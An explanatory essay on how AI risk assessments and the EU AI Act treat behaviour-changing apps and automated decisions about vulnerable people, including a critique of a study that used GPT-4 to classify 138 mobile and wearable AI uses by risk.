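# AI that steers behaviour or makes decisions about vulnerable people: why risk assessments flag it, and whether the flags catch real harm

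## What is being flagged, and the reasons given for it

In an AI risk assessment, a regulator, company or public body judges how much harm an AI system could do, and to whom. The law, official guideline, questionnaire or checklist that the reviewer works from is called an assessment framework. If the reviewer finds cause for concern, the system is flagged, which means that it gets closer scrutiny, its maker takes on extra duties, or the law bans it. The most common flag is "high-risk", which is a legal class with a fixed definition in the European Union's AI Act but often a looser judgement elsewhere.

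Risk assessments repeatedly flag two kinds of use. One is the behaviour-change system, a product designed to change what its users do. A fitness app, for example, sets a daily goal of 8,000 steps, counts them through a phone or wristband, and tracks how many days in a row the user has met the goal. A user on day 60 then has a reason to keep walking, because missing the goal would end the streak.

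The other is the automated decision about someone who depends on the outcome. Software makes or largely determines such a decision, with little or no human judgement. Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis needs help with washing, dressing and meals. A nurse visits, fills in a questionnaire and enters the answers into a program, which returns the number of hours of home care the state will pay for each week. The nurse may have no power to change the number.

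The app and the care program are both on the list because the people they affect may find it hard to see what is happening or do anything about it. The two have little in common technically, since the app tries to influence a choice the user still makes, while the care program decides for the person.

### One message, several kinds of influence

At nine in the evening, a fitness app sends the message "900 steps to go, don't lose your 60-day streak." This could be harmless encouragement or something worse, depending on details the message does not include.

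An app that gives the user evidence that walking is good for the heart, and leaves them to weigh it, is using rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as influence through honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. A nudge is a design choice that steers people towards an option without forbidding the others or significantly changing their cost. For example, the app might preset a step goal and send a reminder that the user can switch off in two taps. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle influences that lead people to better choices.

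Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, instead of giving reasons or information. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated 2026) sorts the main accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion, and the verdict on the evening message differs under each. An influential version of the first account holds that manipulation is hidden influence. The streak is in plain view, so on that account the message is not manipulative. On the pressure account it may well be, because it works like nagging, where the user knows what is happening and gives in anyway. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot dialogues, emphasises an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to. By that standard,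 the answer depends on whether the streak is there for the user's health or to keep them opening the app.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) restricts "manipulation" to influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. But perhaps nobody at the company wrote the streak message with that aim. An algorithm may have tried forty wordings and kept the one that brought the most people back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to treat such a case. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that no manipulation took place, or blame the designers for not taking enough care over how their system would influence people. The last seems the most useful for risk assessment, since it gives a reviewer something to check before anyone is harmed.

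If the app sent the message at nine o'clock because the user's history suggests that they give up at about that time, it used profiling. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. If an insurer's software cancels the user's premium discount after a missed week, it makes an automated decision.

Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues tried to measure the difference between helpful and harmful design in *The transaction test*. In one of their experiments, participants chose between two service packages, the cheaper of which sold their data to third parties. The experimenters had assigned each participant a money value for data protection and kept the discount below it, so the more expensive package was always the better buy. On a plain page, 36% chose the worse package, and this rose to 79% when the page obscured the data terms. The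 same emotional wording and coloured button raised mistakes by 18 percentage points when used to promote the worse package and cut them by 15 when used to promote the better one.

The same persuasive techniques can help or hurt, which suggests that a reviewer who looks only for persuasive features will flag good designs along with bad ones. This does not fully answer the philosophical worry, because the helpful version also steered people by colour and emotion and gave them no reasons. The test also depends on knowing what each person wants. That is easy when an experimenter has assigned the values, but much harder for a fitness app, whose user may have good reasons to skip the walk and go to bed.

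### Two views of vulnerability

Most frameworks include a question about whether a system affects "vulnerable" people, which is usually answered with a list of groups. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, ties vulnerability to membership of a group or category at higher risk of harm. Its examples include women, children, the elderly, the poor, and ethnic or religious minorities. Together these groups make up well over half of humanity, which suggests how difficult it is to identify vulnerable people with a list.

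The rival view is that vulnerability arises from circumstances. Florencia Luna, an Argentine bioethicist, describes it as layers rather than a label. In Just Emergencies' *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), a podcast episode recorded before Argentina legalised abortion in December 2020, Luna gave the example of a woman there with an unwanted pregnancy. The woman was vulnerable because the law did not let her end the pregnancy, not because she was a woman. Poverty or illiteracy could add further layers of vulnerability.

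In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, Luna (2019) treats each layer as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, that does damage only when something triggers it. Hospital staff in the pandemic, for example, were exposed to infection, and the trigger was a lack of proper protective equipment. Some layers also cascade, meaning they create further layers or make existing ones worse. An assessor following this approach identifies the layers, looks for triggers close at hand, and ranks the layers by how harmful and how probable they are. The ranking gives rise to duties to avoid making a layer worse, to remove or at least reduce it, and to enable people to protect themselves. Luna rejects fixed taxonomies for this work because the layers change with the context.

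The American legal theorist Martha Fineman goes further. In *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not*, she argues that vulnerability is universal and constant because everyone has a body and depends on other people, and that no person or group is more vulnerable than another. People differ in their resilience, which they get from families, workplaces, markets and the law. On this theory, even children are not a "vulnerable population", though everyone's vulnerability is easiest to see in childhood.

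Luna and Fineman both reject the list, but Luna's approach lets an assessor compare people by treating those with more layers as more vulnerable, while Fineman's directs attention to institutions. In the home-care example, a reviewer who followed Fineman would spend little time on the woman's diagnosis and much more on whether the agency explains its number and offers her a hearing. *Familiar ethical issues amplified* repeats a standing complaint about universal accounts from the bioethicist Carol Levine and colleagues, that the concept of vulnerability loses its usefulness once it applies to everyone. Fineman would presumably answer that assessors can distinguish between people by their resilience.

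Situational vulnerability, a narrower term that combines elements of both, is exposure to harm that comes from a person's circumstances or state at the time, whatever group they belong to. A healthy, well-paid adult may be highly vulnerable in this sense in the week after a bereavement.

### The argument for flagging

Set out in full, the case for singling out these uses runs as follows:

1. Some people are less able than others to notice, resist or contest an influence or a decision.
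2. The same error costs them more.
3. Software repeats the error at scale.
4. So such uses deserve scrutiny before release.

The evidence for the claim about ability is mixed. Much of it concerns dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices that serve the seller. Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, randomly assigned a representative sample of American consumers to a control group or to mild or aggressive dark patterns, and found that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild ones. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, used a more realistic set-up, a fictitious trading platform on which people who accepted the offer had to pay real money. There, the dark patterns worked about equally well whatever a user's income or education and, to some degree, age. Fewer users completed the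 purchase when they had to enter payment details after the manipulation, which means that a stored card and a single click leave people more exposed.

Rushing people can also distort their choices. In another experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, with 7,430 participants in six European countries, 38% made choices on a neutral page that contradicted their own stated valuations. Time pressure alone raised that share to 45%, nearly as much as dark patterns without time pressure, which raised it to 47%.

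For ordinary adults, then, circumstances look like a better guide than demographics. This doesn't extend to everyone, because income and schooling are proxies for adult consumers, and researchers can learn very little from them about a seven-year-old or a person with dementia. Shopping experiments also don't test whether people can contest a decision. To challenge her care hours, the woman with multiple sclerosis has to understand how the program calculated them, meet a deadline and perhaps find a lawyer, all while ill.

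The least disputed part of the argument is that an error harms some people more than others. A wrong step goal gives most users a sore calf. If the care program allots ten hours a week too few, someone with money hires a carer and someone with a large family relies on relatives. A person with neither may miss meals and medication, then fall, then become unable to live at home. This is the cascade Luna describes. In Fineman's terms, the three households differ only in resilience.

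Scale is one reason for concern. A caseworker who misreads a rule about night-time care harms people on one caseload, perhaps sixty of them. The same mistake in a program that serves 20,000 people affects everyone the rule covers on the same day. Behaviour-change systems also raise concern about precision. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, name micro-targeting, large-scale use and constant feedback as the advantages that AI would bring to subliminal influence. They add that there was no concrete evidence of AI having used subliminal techniques on anyone, and it is doubtful that these techniques work. But a fitness app has the same advantages when it uses visible streaks to motivate people. The argument about scale also tends to leave out that an agency can correct one program overnight, whereas the scattered errors of three hundred caseworkers may never be found.

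The conclusion also assumes that a review before release would find the problem. This is plausible for the care program, because its rules already exist and a reviewer can run test cases through them. The problem with the evening message is harder to find, because the message may not exist yet on launch day. A reviewer would have to examine the rule the app uses to select messages and recognize that rewarding only return visits will eventually produce something like the streak.

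### Too broad, too narrow

Critics of group labels say that they include people who are not vulnerable and miss people who are. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that a list of vulnerable groups is never complete, because there is always another group that belongs on it. They describe a user who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which category's rules should apply. Somebody may also become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a lost job, without ever matching a category on the list. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, note that even children's exposure varies with privilege and with the decisions that guardians and platforms make for them. In consumer research, Zac and colleagues similarly cite a survey of Americans in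 which decision-making biases varied more among the best-educated people than between the best and the least educated.

Xu and colleagues would nevertheless keep group membership as a prior, a starting estimate that other evidence can raise or lower. For minors, they think it is the only prior available, because the most important risk often leaves no sign in the conversation. That risk is that a chatbot shapes a child's idea of relationships before the child can question it. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* argues that the label is useful if it alerts reviewers to concerns about harm or consent that they would otherwise miss, even if other concepts already cover those concerns. Group labels also help before release, when there are no users to observe and a reviewer has little to go on except the system's design and the kinds of people likely to encounter it.

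This justifies using the label as a reason to look more closely, but not as a reason to pass everything that lacks it. When a design works on nearly everybody, a rule that protects everybody is better. For this reason, Zac and colleagues support the broad restrictions on dark patterns in the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Protection that keeps help away

Another worry is that scrutiny keeps useful technology from those who need it most. Xu and colleagues report documented cases in which companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. If the chatbot is taken away, these students still lack friends, and some move to unsupervised models.

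Medical research has had this problem for longer. Ethics committees that classify a stigmatised population as vulnerable frequently protect it by excluding it from studies, according to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how this exclusion leaves little knowledge about people with mental illness, who end up less protected than before. A company that wants to avoid a flag on a consumer product could similarly write "not for under-18s or people with a medical condition" into its terms, never test the product with either group, and still sell it to both.

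Protecting vulnerable people can also require intruding on their privacy. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues start with a journalist's request to use facial recognition and emotion detection to count the children in monetised YouTube family videos, in support of stricter regulation. To shield the children from exposure, the researchers would have had to expose them again by extracting and labelling their faces. An app that must treat users with eating disorders differently has a similar problem, because it first has to work out which users have them, which is a very sensitive form of profiling.

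Defenders of flagging answer that a flag does not have to be a ban. It can require a maker to test with the people concerned, or an agency to give reasons and hear appeals. To limit intrusion, a company can change a feature for all users instead of sorting them, or, as Xu and colleagues propose, respond to signs of trouble in the current conversation and let that assessment expire afterwards. The objection is much weaker if makers carry out their duties, but it stands if they leave the market or exclude the listed groups.

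### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three terms help to judge whether a flag works. A hit is a flagged use that causes harm, a miss is an unflagged use that causes harm, and a false alarm is a flagged use that causes no harm. In an invented set of 100 products, 12 turn out to be harmful, and a framework flags 30 of the 100.

| | Caused harm | Caused no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (hits) | 21 (false alarms) | 30 |
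| Not flagged | 3 (misses) | 67 | 70 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The framework caught 9 of the 12 harmful products (75%), but 21 of its 30 flags (70%) fell on harmless ones. Neither percentage means much alone, because flagging all 100 products would catch every harmful one but also raise 88 false alarms. A fairer summary than either figure alone may be that a flagged product was seven times as likely to do harm as an unflagged one (30% against about 4%).

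Whether 21 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag triggers a review, all reviews take the same effort, and each review of a harmful product prevents the harm, then thirty reviews prevent nine harms. The framework is worthwhile if preventing the average harm is worth more than the effort of 30 ÷ 9, or about 3.3, reviews. That is a low bar if a review is a two-day questionnaire. If a flag means a ban, each false alarm deprives users of everything a harmless product would have done for them, and 21 may be too many.

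The count leaves out the harm that flags prevent, because it covers only what happened, not what would have happened without them. Suppose the reviews lead the makers of six of the nine dangerous flagged products to repair them before release. The record will then show three hits, 27 false alarms and the same three misses. The framework will seem to have caught only half of the harmful products, and 90% of its flags will look mistaken, even though it protected the users of six products. If the makers had repaired all nine, the record would show no hits at all.

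An investigator can partly get around this problem by comparing the version of a product submitted for review with the version sold, or by finding a similar product in a country where no flag applied. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the maker may have changed something that was never dangerous, and countries differ in how they record harm as well as in how they regulate.

Unrecorded harm also distorts the table, and probably not at random. The people whom the argument for flagging describes as least able to contest a decision are also the least likely to leave evidence that it harmed them. If the woman with multiple sclerosis loses ten hours of care and is too ill to appeal, there is no complaint on record. If the program that cut her hours was flagged, the flag is then counted as a false alarm, and if it wasn't, the program is counted as sound.

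## A study that sorted 138 mobile and wearable uses by risk

The claim that vulnerable users and attempts to change behaviour make a phone or wearable product high-risk comes from *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, all at Nokia Bell Labs, used a language model to generate 138 uses of AI in mobile devices, sort them by risk under the EU's AI Act and list their benefits. They wanted a faster alternative to expert reviews, which are expensive and tend to cover one product at a time.

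### One wristband, three prompts

The method describes every use in five parts. In *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023) derived them from Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, by asking what someone needs to know to decide whether an application belongs on the list. The domain is the sector, the purpose is the goal, and the capability is what the technology does. The user operates the system, and the subject is the person it affects. For a wristband that tells parents where their child is, the domain is family life, the purpose is safety, the capability is location tracking, the user is the parent and the subject is the child.

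In the first prompt, the researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to act as a senior specialist in mobile and wearable systems. They gave it a list of sensors, definitions of the five parts, and 46 domains, some from Annex III and others from elsewhere in the Act, and asked for three uses in each domain. The child's wristband appears in the resulting list next to health monitoring for elderly people and a shared family calendar. Two of the researchers judged that all 138 uses were realistic and that 128 already existed. The list also includes smart canes and GPS collars for livestock, but no companion chatbot.

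The second prompt gave GPT-4 the role of a compliance expert, along with articles from the Act and Annex III. The model had to restate each use in the five parts, label it unacceptable, high-risk or low-risk, justify the label, and name the relevant article. GPT-4 labelled the wristband high-risk because it may affect children.

The researchers used the third prompt to ask GPT-4 which of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals the use would advance. The wristband's entry lists health, sustainable cities, and peace and justice, but also gender equality and "decent work and economic growth". Locating a child has no obvious connection to economic growth. The researchers agreed with GPT-4 on only 61% of the benefits, compared with 85% of the risk labels.

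After corrections, 80 uses were high-risk, 57 were low-risk and one was unacceptable. The unacceptable one was surveillance with mobile cameras in public spaces.

### What the 85% measures

To get the 85% figure, two of the researchers labelled every use by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4's. They took the disputed uses to the rest of the team and to a compliance specialist at TU Delft, a Dutch university, who agreed with their labels. In every error, GPT-4 had labelled a use "low risk" that the humans labelled "high risk". The errors concerned vulnerable groups, personalisation, government and democracy, and critical infrastructure.

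The overall percentage overstates how well GPT-4 caught high-risk uses, because its errors were all failures to flag them. By the researchers' standard, it raised no false alarms about high-risk uses. It got 15% of the 138 uses wrong, or about 21. If it missed 21 of the 80 uses that finally counted as high-risk, it caught 59, or about 74%. The paper does not list the individual errors, so the child's wristband may have been among them.

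The specialist looked only at the disputed uses, so this check could not have revealed a mistake that GPT-4 and the researchers both made.

Constantinides and colleagues also recruited nine reviewers through Prolific, an online panel of paid survey participants. All nine had listed their job function as "legal". Three reviewers assessed each use, and all three agreed on the risk level for 48% of the uses. The subjects they disagreed on included tracking children and elderly people. The majority view matched GPT-4's label for 128 of the 138 uses (92.75%).

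This is probably weaker confirmation than the 85%, although it looks stronger, because the survey showed reviewers GPT-4's label before asking whether they agreed with it. Each reviewer took 40 to 60 minutes over 46 uses, which left about a minute per use to assess the label and its justification, explain their own view and choose the relevant development goals. To catch careless reviewers, the researchers included a social scoring system based on facial recognition, which the Act prohibits, and labelled it low-risk. They excluded anyone who failed to correct the label. This check would not catch reviewers who read the material but deferred to GPT-4 when its answer was plausible.

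There is some evidence that the reviewers deferred to the labels they were shown. Their majority votes overturned only ten labels, while the researchers and their specialist had found about 21 wrong. If the survey showed GPT-4's original labels, as the paper's description suggests, the reviewers accepted at least eleven labels that the specialist had rejected.

The researchers, the specialist and the reviewers all judged which label fitted a one-line description. Nobody checked whether such products had hurt anyone, so the 85% doesn't show how many of the 80 flags were false alarms.

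### Three themes and a checklist

To find out why some uses were high-risk, two of the researchers sorted the reasons for the labels on digital sticky notes, over four meetings that took eight hours in total. The low-risk uses mostly concerned the environment and logistics, such as soil sensors that help farmers to save water. The high-risk uses fell under three themes:

- **Sensitive data**, such as facial images, voice prints, the way a person walks, and financial records.
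- **Vulnerable groups**, meaning children, the elderly, migrants and people with disabilities.
- **Automated decision-making**, which here meant uses designed to influence habits, with possible damage to mental health and social life. The example was recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, songs or videos to show someone.

The last theme labels behaviour-change systems as automated decisions. A team building a fitness app with streaks could see "automated decision-making" on a form and honestly answer that their product doesn't do any.

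The themes also fit the study's table of uses rather loosely. Only four of the table's 80 high-risk labels are based on the vulnerability of the people affected: those for wristbands for children, wristbands for elderly people, smart canes for people with impaired vision, and earbuds for people with impaired hearing. Another four are based on a clause about recommender systems. A much more common reason is that the AI is a "safety component", which the table gives for about 25 uses, including smart thermostats and an app for investment advice.

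Many of the products that most obviously try to change behaviour are labelled low-risk, including fitness tracking on smartwatches, personalised advertising, and tracking user interactions to increase engagement. The app that sends "don't lose your 60-day streak" at nine in the evening would be low-risk on this list. Some nearly identical uses have different labels. An app for "facilitating social connections" is high-risk, but one for "facilitating social networking" is low-risk. Music and video recommendations through earbuds are high-risk, but personalised content recommendations in a mobile app are not.

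The researchers turned the themes into a checklist for designers of mobile products. It has five sections: the intended use, the data, the risks, the mitigations and legal compliance. The risks section asks about vulnerable groups and about automated decisions aimed at changing behaviour. Constantinides and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point and hope it will keep people from rejecting useful technology simply because it carries risks.

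The section on intended use may be the most helpful, because a team has to write down who the user and the subject are. For the wristband, this shows that the person who agrees to the tracking is not the person being tracked. The section on risks has a weaker basis. GPT-4 had the draft law's text when it justified its labels, and the researchers corrected those justifications and derived their themes from them. If the text mentions vulnerable groups, the justifications will tend to mention them too, so the themes are better evidence of what the draft law emphasised than of which products hurt people.

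### Draft law and voluntary codes

The researchers worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal and the June 2023 amendments, published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Those amendments were a negotiating position. Parliament adopted them by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the matter back for talks with the other EU institutions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file.

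Even under the draft, the paper had little support for labelling the wristband high-risk. It cites Article 69 and amendment 634, and quotes the phrase "may affect vulnerable persons or groups of persons". In the amendment, this phrase belongs to a list of topics for voluntary codes of conduct. A company that adopted such a code would assess how far its systems may affect children, the elderly, migrants and people with disabilities. Article 69 was also written largely for systems outside the high-risk class. The preceding paragraph of the article encourages codes for voluntarily applying the high-risk requirements to systems "other than high-risk AI systems".

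The study's table gives a different reason, amendment 38, which it summarises as exploiting the vulnerabilities of children and other people. That amendment rewrote a recital (a passage explaining the law's purpose) about manipulative systems that the Act would ban. The wristband would be prohibited, not high-risk, if it exploited a child's vulnerability to distort the child's behaviour and caused significant harm, but reporting a location to a parent does not do this. The table's summary also follows the Commission's original wording, which Parliament had replaced with a broader sentence covering personality traits and social or economic situation.

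The recommender systems had a stronger case for being classed as high-risk for a while, because Amendment 740 would have added some of them to the list. It covered only those that very large social media platforms use to recommend content made by users, so it would not have applied to music through earbuds in general. The adopted Act left the entry out, and *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) does not include recommender systems among the high-risk areas in its summary of the Act.

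Under the adopted Act, there are two routes into the high-risk class, as Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) explains. Either the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a car or a toy, or is itself such a product, or its intended purpose appears in Annex III. Affecting a vulnerable group is not a route of its own. Many of the study's labels would therefore change or need a different justification:

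| Use in the study | Ground for "high-risk" in the study | Likely result under the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a child with a wristband | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Not high-risk, unless the product route applies |
| Recommending music and videos | Recommender systems | Not high-risk |
| Unlocking a phone with the owner's face | Biometric identification | Not high-risk, because the entry excludes confirming a claimed identity |
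| Tracking emotions to improve well-being | Biometric identification or categorisation | High-risk if the app infers emotions from biometric data |
| Monitoring employees with smart badges | Safety component | High-risk, but as monitoring of workers |
| Tracking eligibility for social benefits | Eligibility for public benefits | High-risk if an authority uses it to decide who qualifies |

The product route is narrow. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the AI must be a safety component or a regulated product itself, and the rules for that product must also require an outside body to assess it before sale. A location watch is not obviously a toy, and it may not contain AI. *Device to Remotely Track and Locate the Position of a Child* (2020) reports that most trackers on the market at the time only checked GPS coordinates against a boundary,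 which is a fixed rule. The device proposed in that paper learns a child's usual routes and calculates the probability that the child is on one of them, so it is much more likely to count as AI.

A wristband that neither route covers probably falls into the lowest class. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act only encourages codes of conduct and voluntary compliance for that class. Article 69 of the draft would have treated the wristband in much the same way.

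Constantinides and colleagues advised readers to have lawyers check results like theirs, but they also weren't applying quite the same test as the Act. When they labelled uses by hand, they considered the effect on privacy, the likelihood of bad outcomes and the type of data. They also suggest that privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place, could turn a high-risk use into a low-risk one. These are sensible considerations, but the Act starts from a system's intended purpose, and better data protection does not take a purpose off the list. The study's "high-risk" is closer to the looser, everyday sense of the term, so its figure of 80 out of 138 is not an estimate of how many wearable uses the Act regulates.

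### What testers found in children's watches

The label could still have been useful if it had pointed to the right danger. Seven years before the study appeared, the security firm mnemonic tested four GPS watches for children and found significant flaws in three of them. The flaws were not technically difficult to exploit, and in two of the watches they let an outsider secretly take control. The Norwegian Consumer Council announced the results in *Significant security flaws in smartwatches for children* (2017) and warned that strangers could track children and eavesdrop on them.

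The safety features were unreliable too, and the full report, the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#WatchOut* (2017), has a section headed "A false sense of security". A parent who trusts the watch may let a child walk home alone when they otherwise would not, so a failed location alert can be worse than no alert. The problem extended beyond Norway, since such watches were on sale in many European countries, according to *New research reveals alarming security flaws in smartwatches for children* (2017), a statement from the European consumer federation BEUC.

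Two of the sellers, Gator Norge and GPSforBarn, soon said they had fixed all the flaws. In December, the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Critical security flaws remain in smartwatches for kids* (2017) reported that the flaws were as bad as before, and in one case worse.

The children were vulnerable partly because of their age and partly because of how the product works. Their parents chose the watch, a child could not tell whether it was secure, and the children wore it precisely when no parent was around. The study's label reflects only their age. The stated reasons for it were that the wristband affects children or exploits their vulnerabilities, whereas the testers found poor security and unreliable functions. Both faults can occur without AI, and poor security would expose an adult in the same way. Yet the study rated location sharing through smartwatches as low-risk when the described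 use did not mention children.

The watch deserved its flag, but the stated reason was wrong. A reviewer who relied on that reason would have looked for manipulation, found none and passed the watch, while one who took "affects children" as a reason to look more closely might have ordered a security test and found the flaws. Constantinides and colleagues discuss security weaknesses in wearables elsewhere in their paper, and their checklist has sections on data and mitigations where a team could address them. For this watch, the checklist would probably have been more useful than the label.

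The tests are weak evidence that the flag caught real harm. The testers showed that strangers could track children, but not that any had done so. The tests also covered only four watches in 2017, so they are weak evidence about the models on sale now.

### Later attempts to automate the work

The study's main legal problem was its reliance on the 2023 draft, which put the recommender systems of large platforms on the high-risk list. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in reading a statute, but even a perfect reader who had only that draft would classify those systems as high-risk.

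Davvetas and colleagues built a larger test of whether language models can assign the Act's risk levels. They read the Act and turned its rules into flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, then had a language model write 339 scenarios to fit four classes, including 70 prohibited uses and 86 high-risk ones. The system they tested looks up relevant passages before it answers. Its F1 score was 0.87 on prohibited uses and 0.85 on high-risk ones. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught, and reaches 1 when both are perfect.

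If GPT-4 caught 59 of the 80 high-risk wearable uses and raised no false alarms, its F1 score in the 2024 study is also about 0.85. The two tests are too different for a fair comparison, but the calculation shows that a model can score 0.85 while missing about a quarter of the high-risk uses. The newer test may also be easier than classifying real products. A model was told to write its scenarios to fit a given class, while a company describing its own product has reasons to be vague, especially about features that might be flagged.

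People working without such tools can err in the other direction. In preliminary research for *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a project to explain AI risks to the public, participants asked to think of uses of a technology came up with mostly high-risk ones and gave too much attention to risks relative to benefits. The project team then used prompts from ExploreGen, a tool that generates uses and assigns them risk levels under the Act. To check the labels, the team asked three compliance experts from their own company to assess 18 of the uses. The sample was small, but the experts at least had to supply their own labels and reasons.

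Other tests cover related tasks. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) examines whether language models can judge if a system already classed as high-risk meets its legal duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tests AI assistants with questions about the Act, including whether every system covered by Annex III is automatically high-risk. The answer is no, because a listed system can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. A classifier that only matches a product to the list would misclassify such systems.

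*LITMUS* (2026) addresses the quality of the justifications. It writes a risk summary for a proposed use of AI, retrieves sources and checks individual claims against them. By default it searches the public web, but a team can restrict it to a chosen set of documents. That restriction seems essential for legal questions, because the web still holds the superseded drafts. Checking claims one at a time may also not be enough. Constantinides and colleagues quoted amendment 634 accurately on vulnerable persons but were mistaken about what the amendment does.

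Another approach is to set aside the legal class and look for similar products that have already caused trouble. Farsight, an earlier tool, retrieves incident reports whose wording resembles a developer's prompt. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents for a new product by comparing explicit attributes, including how the product works technically, how its maker operates it and how people use it. For a child's watch, these might include a microphone, a mobile connection and a wearer who is away from their parents. A search on them would have a fair chance of finding the Norwegian tests, including the security problem that the study's label missed. But it would work only if somebody had entered those tests in the incident collection, even though they found flaws in the watches and no victims were recorded.

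## The EU AI Act: banned practices, listed uses and the gap between them

The AI Act mentions children, older people and people with disabilities in several places, but not in its test for whether a system is high-risk. The Act bans a few practices, including the exploitation of vulnerable people. It imposes demanding duties on high-risk systems, which it defines by product type and by purpose. Chatbots and some other systems must disclose that they are AI, and most remaining software faces no new obligations. A product that affects vulnerable people can fall into any of these categories.

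### What a regulator must show for a ban

Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation. A regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
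4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", whatever technique they use. Again, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A talking toy can break this ban by openly promising a six-year-old digital rewards for climbing a bookcase.

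The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) is the main guide to both bans, but it does not bind the courts. Its examples on children, summarised by the law firm Wiggin, include a toy that encourages increasingly risky challenges and a game that analyses how each child plays in order to give out personalised rewards on an addictive schedule. On disability, the Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual capacity to sell them expensive medical products. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds chatbots that promote self-harm, which fall under the first ban, and systems that target older people with scams, which fall under the second.

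According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, "vulnerabilities" covers cognitive, emotional, physical and other kinds of susceptibility, but toys, games and learning apps that generally benefit children stay outside the ban. The susceptibility must also come from one of the three grounds. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it. The same reasoning would probably exclude the well-paid adult in the week after a bereavement. Much situational vulnerability therefore falls outside the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and a regulator would have to rely on the manipulation ban, where it must also prove a forbidden technique.

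Both bans allow what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists the usual signs of lawful persuasion: the system operates transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with the relevant law. The fitness app's message "don't lose your 60-day streak" would very likely qualify, because the streak is visible, most users can judge for themselves whether to go out, and a sore calf is not significant harm.

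Both bans cover effects as well as aims, so it would not help the company to say that nobody had planned the message. The Commission thinks the first ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from user feedback. An algorithm that tested forty wordings and kept the most effective one could therefore fall under that ban if the harm were serious enough.

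The harm requirement makes the bans narrow. It also makes them hard to apply early, because no authority has to approve a product under Article 5 before it goes on sale. The maker judges its own design, and a regulator usually steps in once there is something to investigate. Article 5 carries the Act's heaviest fines, but it works more by punishing violations than by checking products in advance.

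In 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two bans that don't depend on proof of distorted behaviour. Nobody may sell or use AI to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. A maker breaks the rule if the system is intended for this, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The second test applies whatever the maker says the system is for. The bans on manipulation and exploitation contain no comparable duty to build in safeguards.

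### Two routes into the high-risk class

If a system isn't banned, Article 6 determines whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the most detailed reading of that article. These guidelines are not binding either.

The first of the two routes covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a toy or radio equipment, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. According to the European Commission, the AI in a toy stays high-risk even if the toymaker can avoid that assessment by following official standards.

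A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. In the Commission's examples, software that recommends music in a connected toy isn't a safety component, because a poor recommendation wouldn't endanger anyone. Nor is a thermostat that learns a household's routine, if the worst outcome is a cold room. In July, the European Parliament and Council added much of this interpretation to the Act, which now excludes AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

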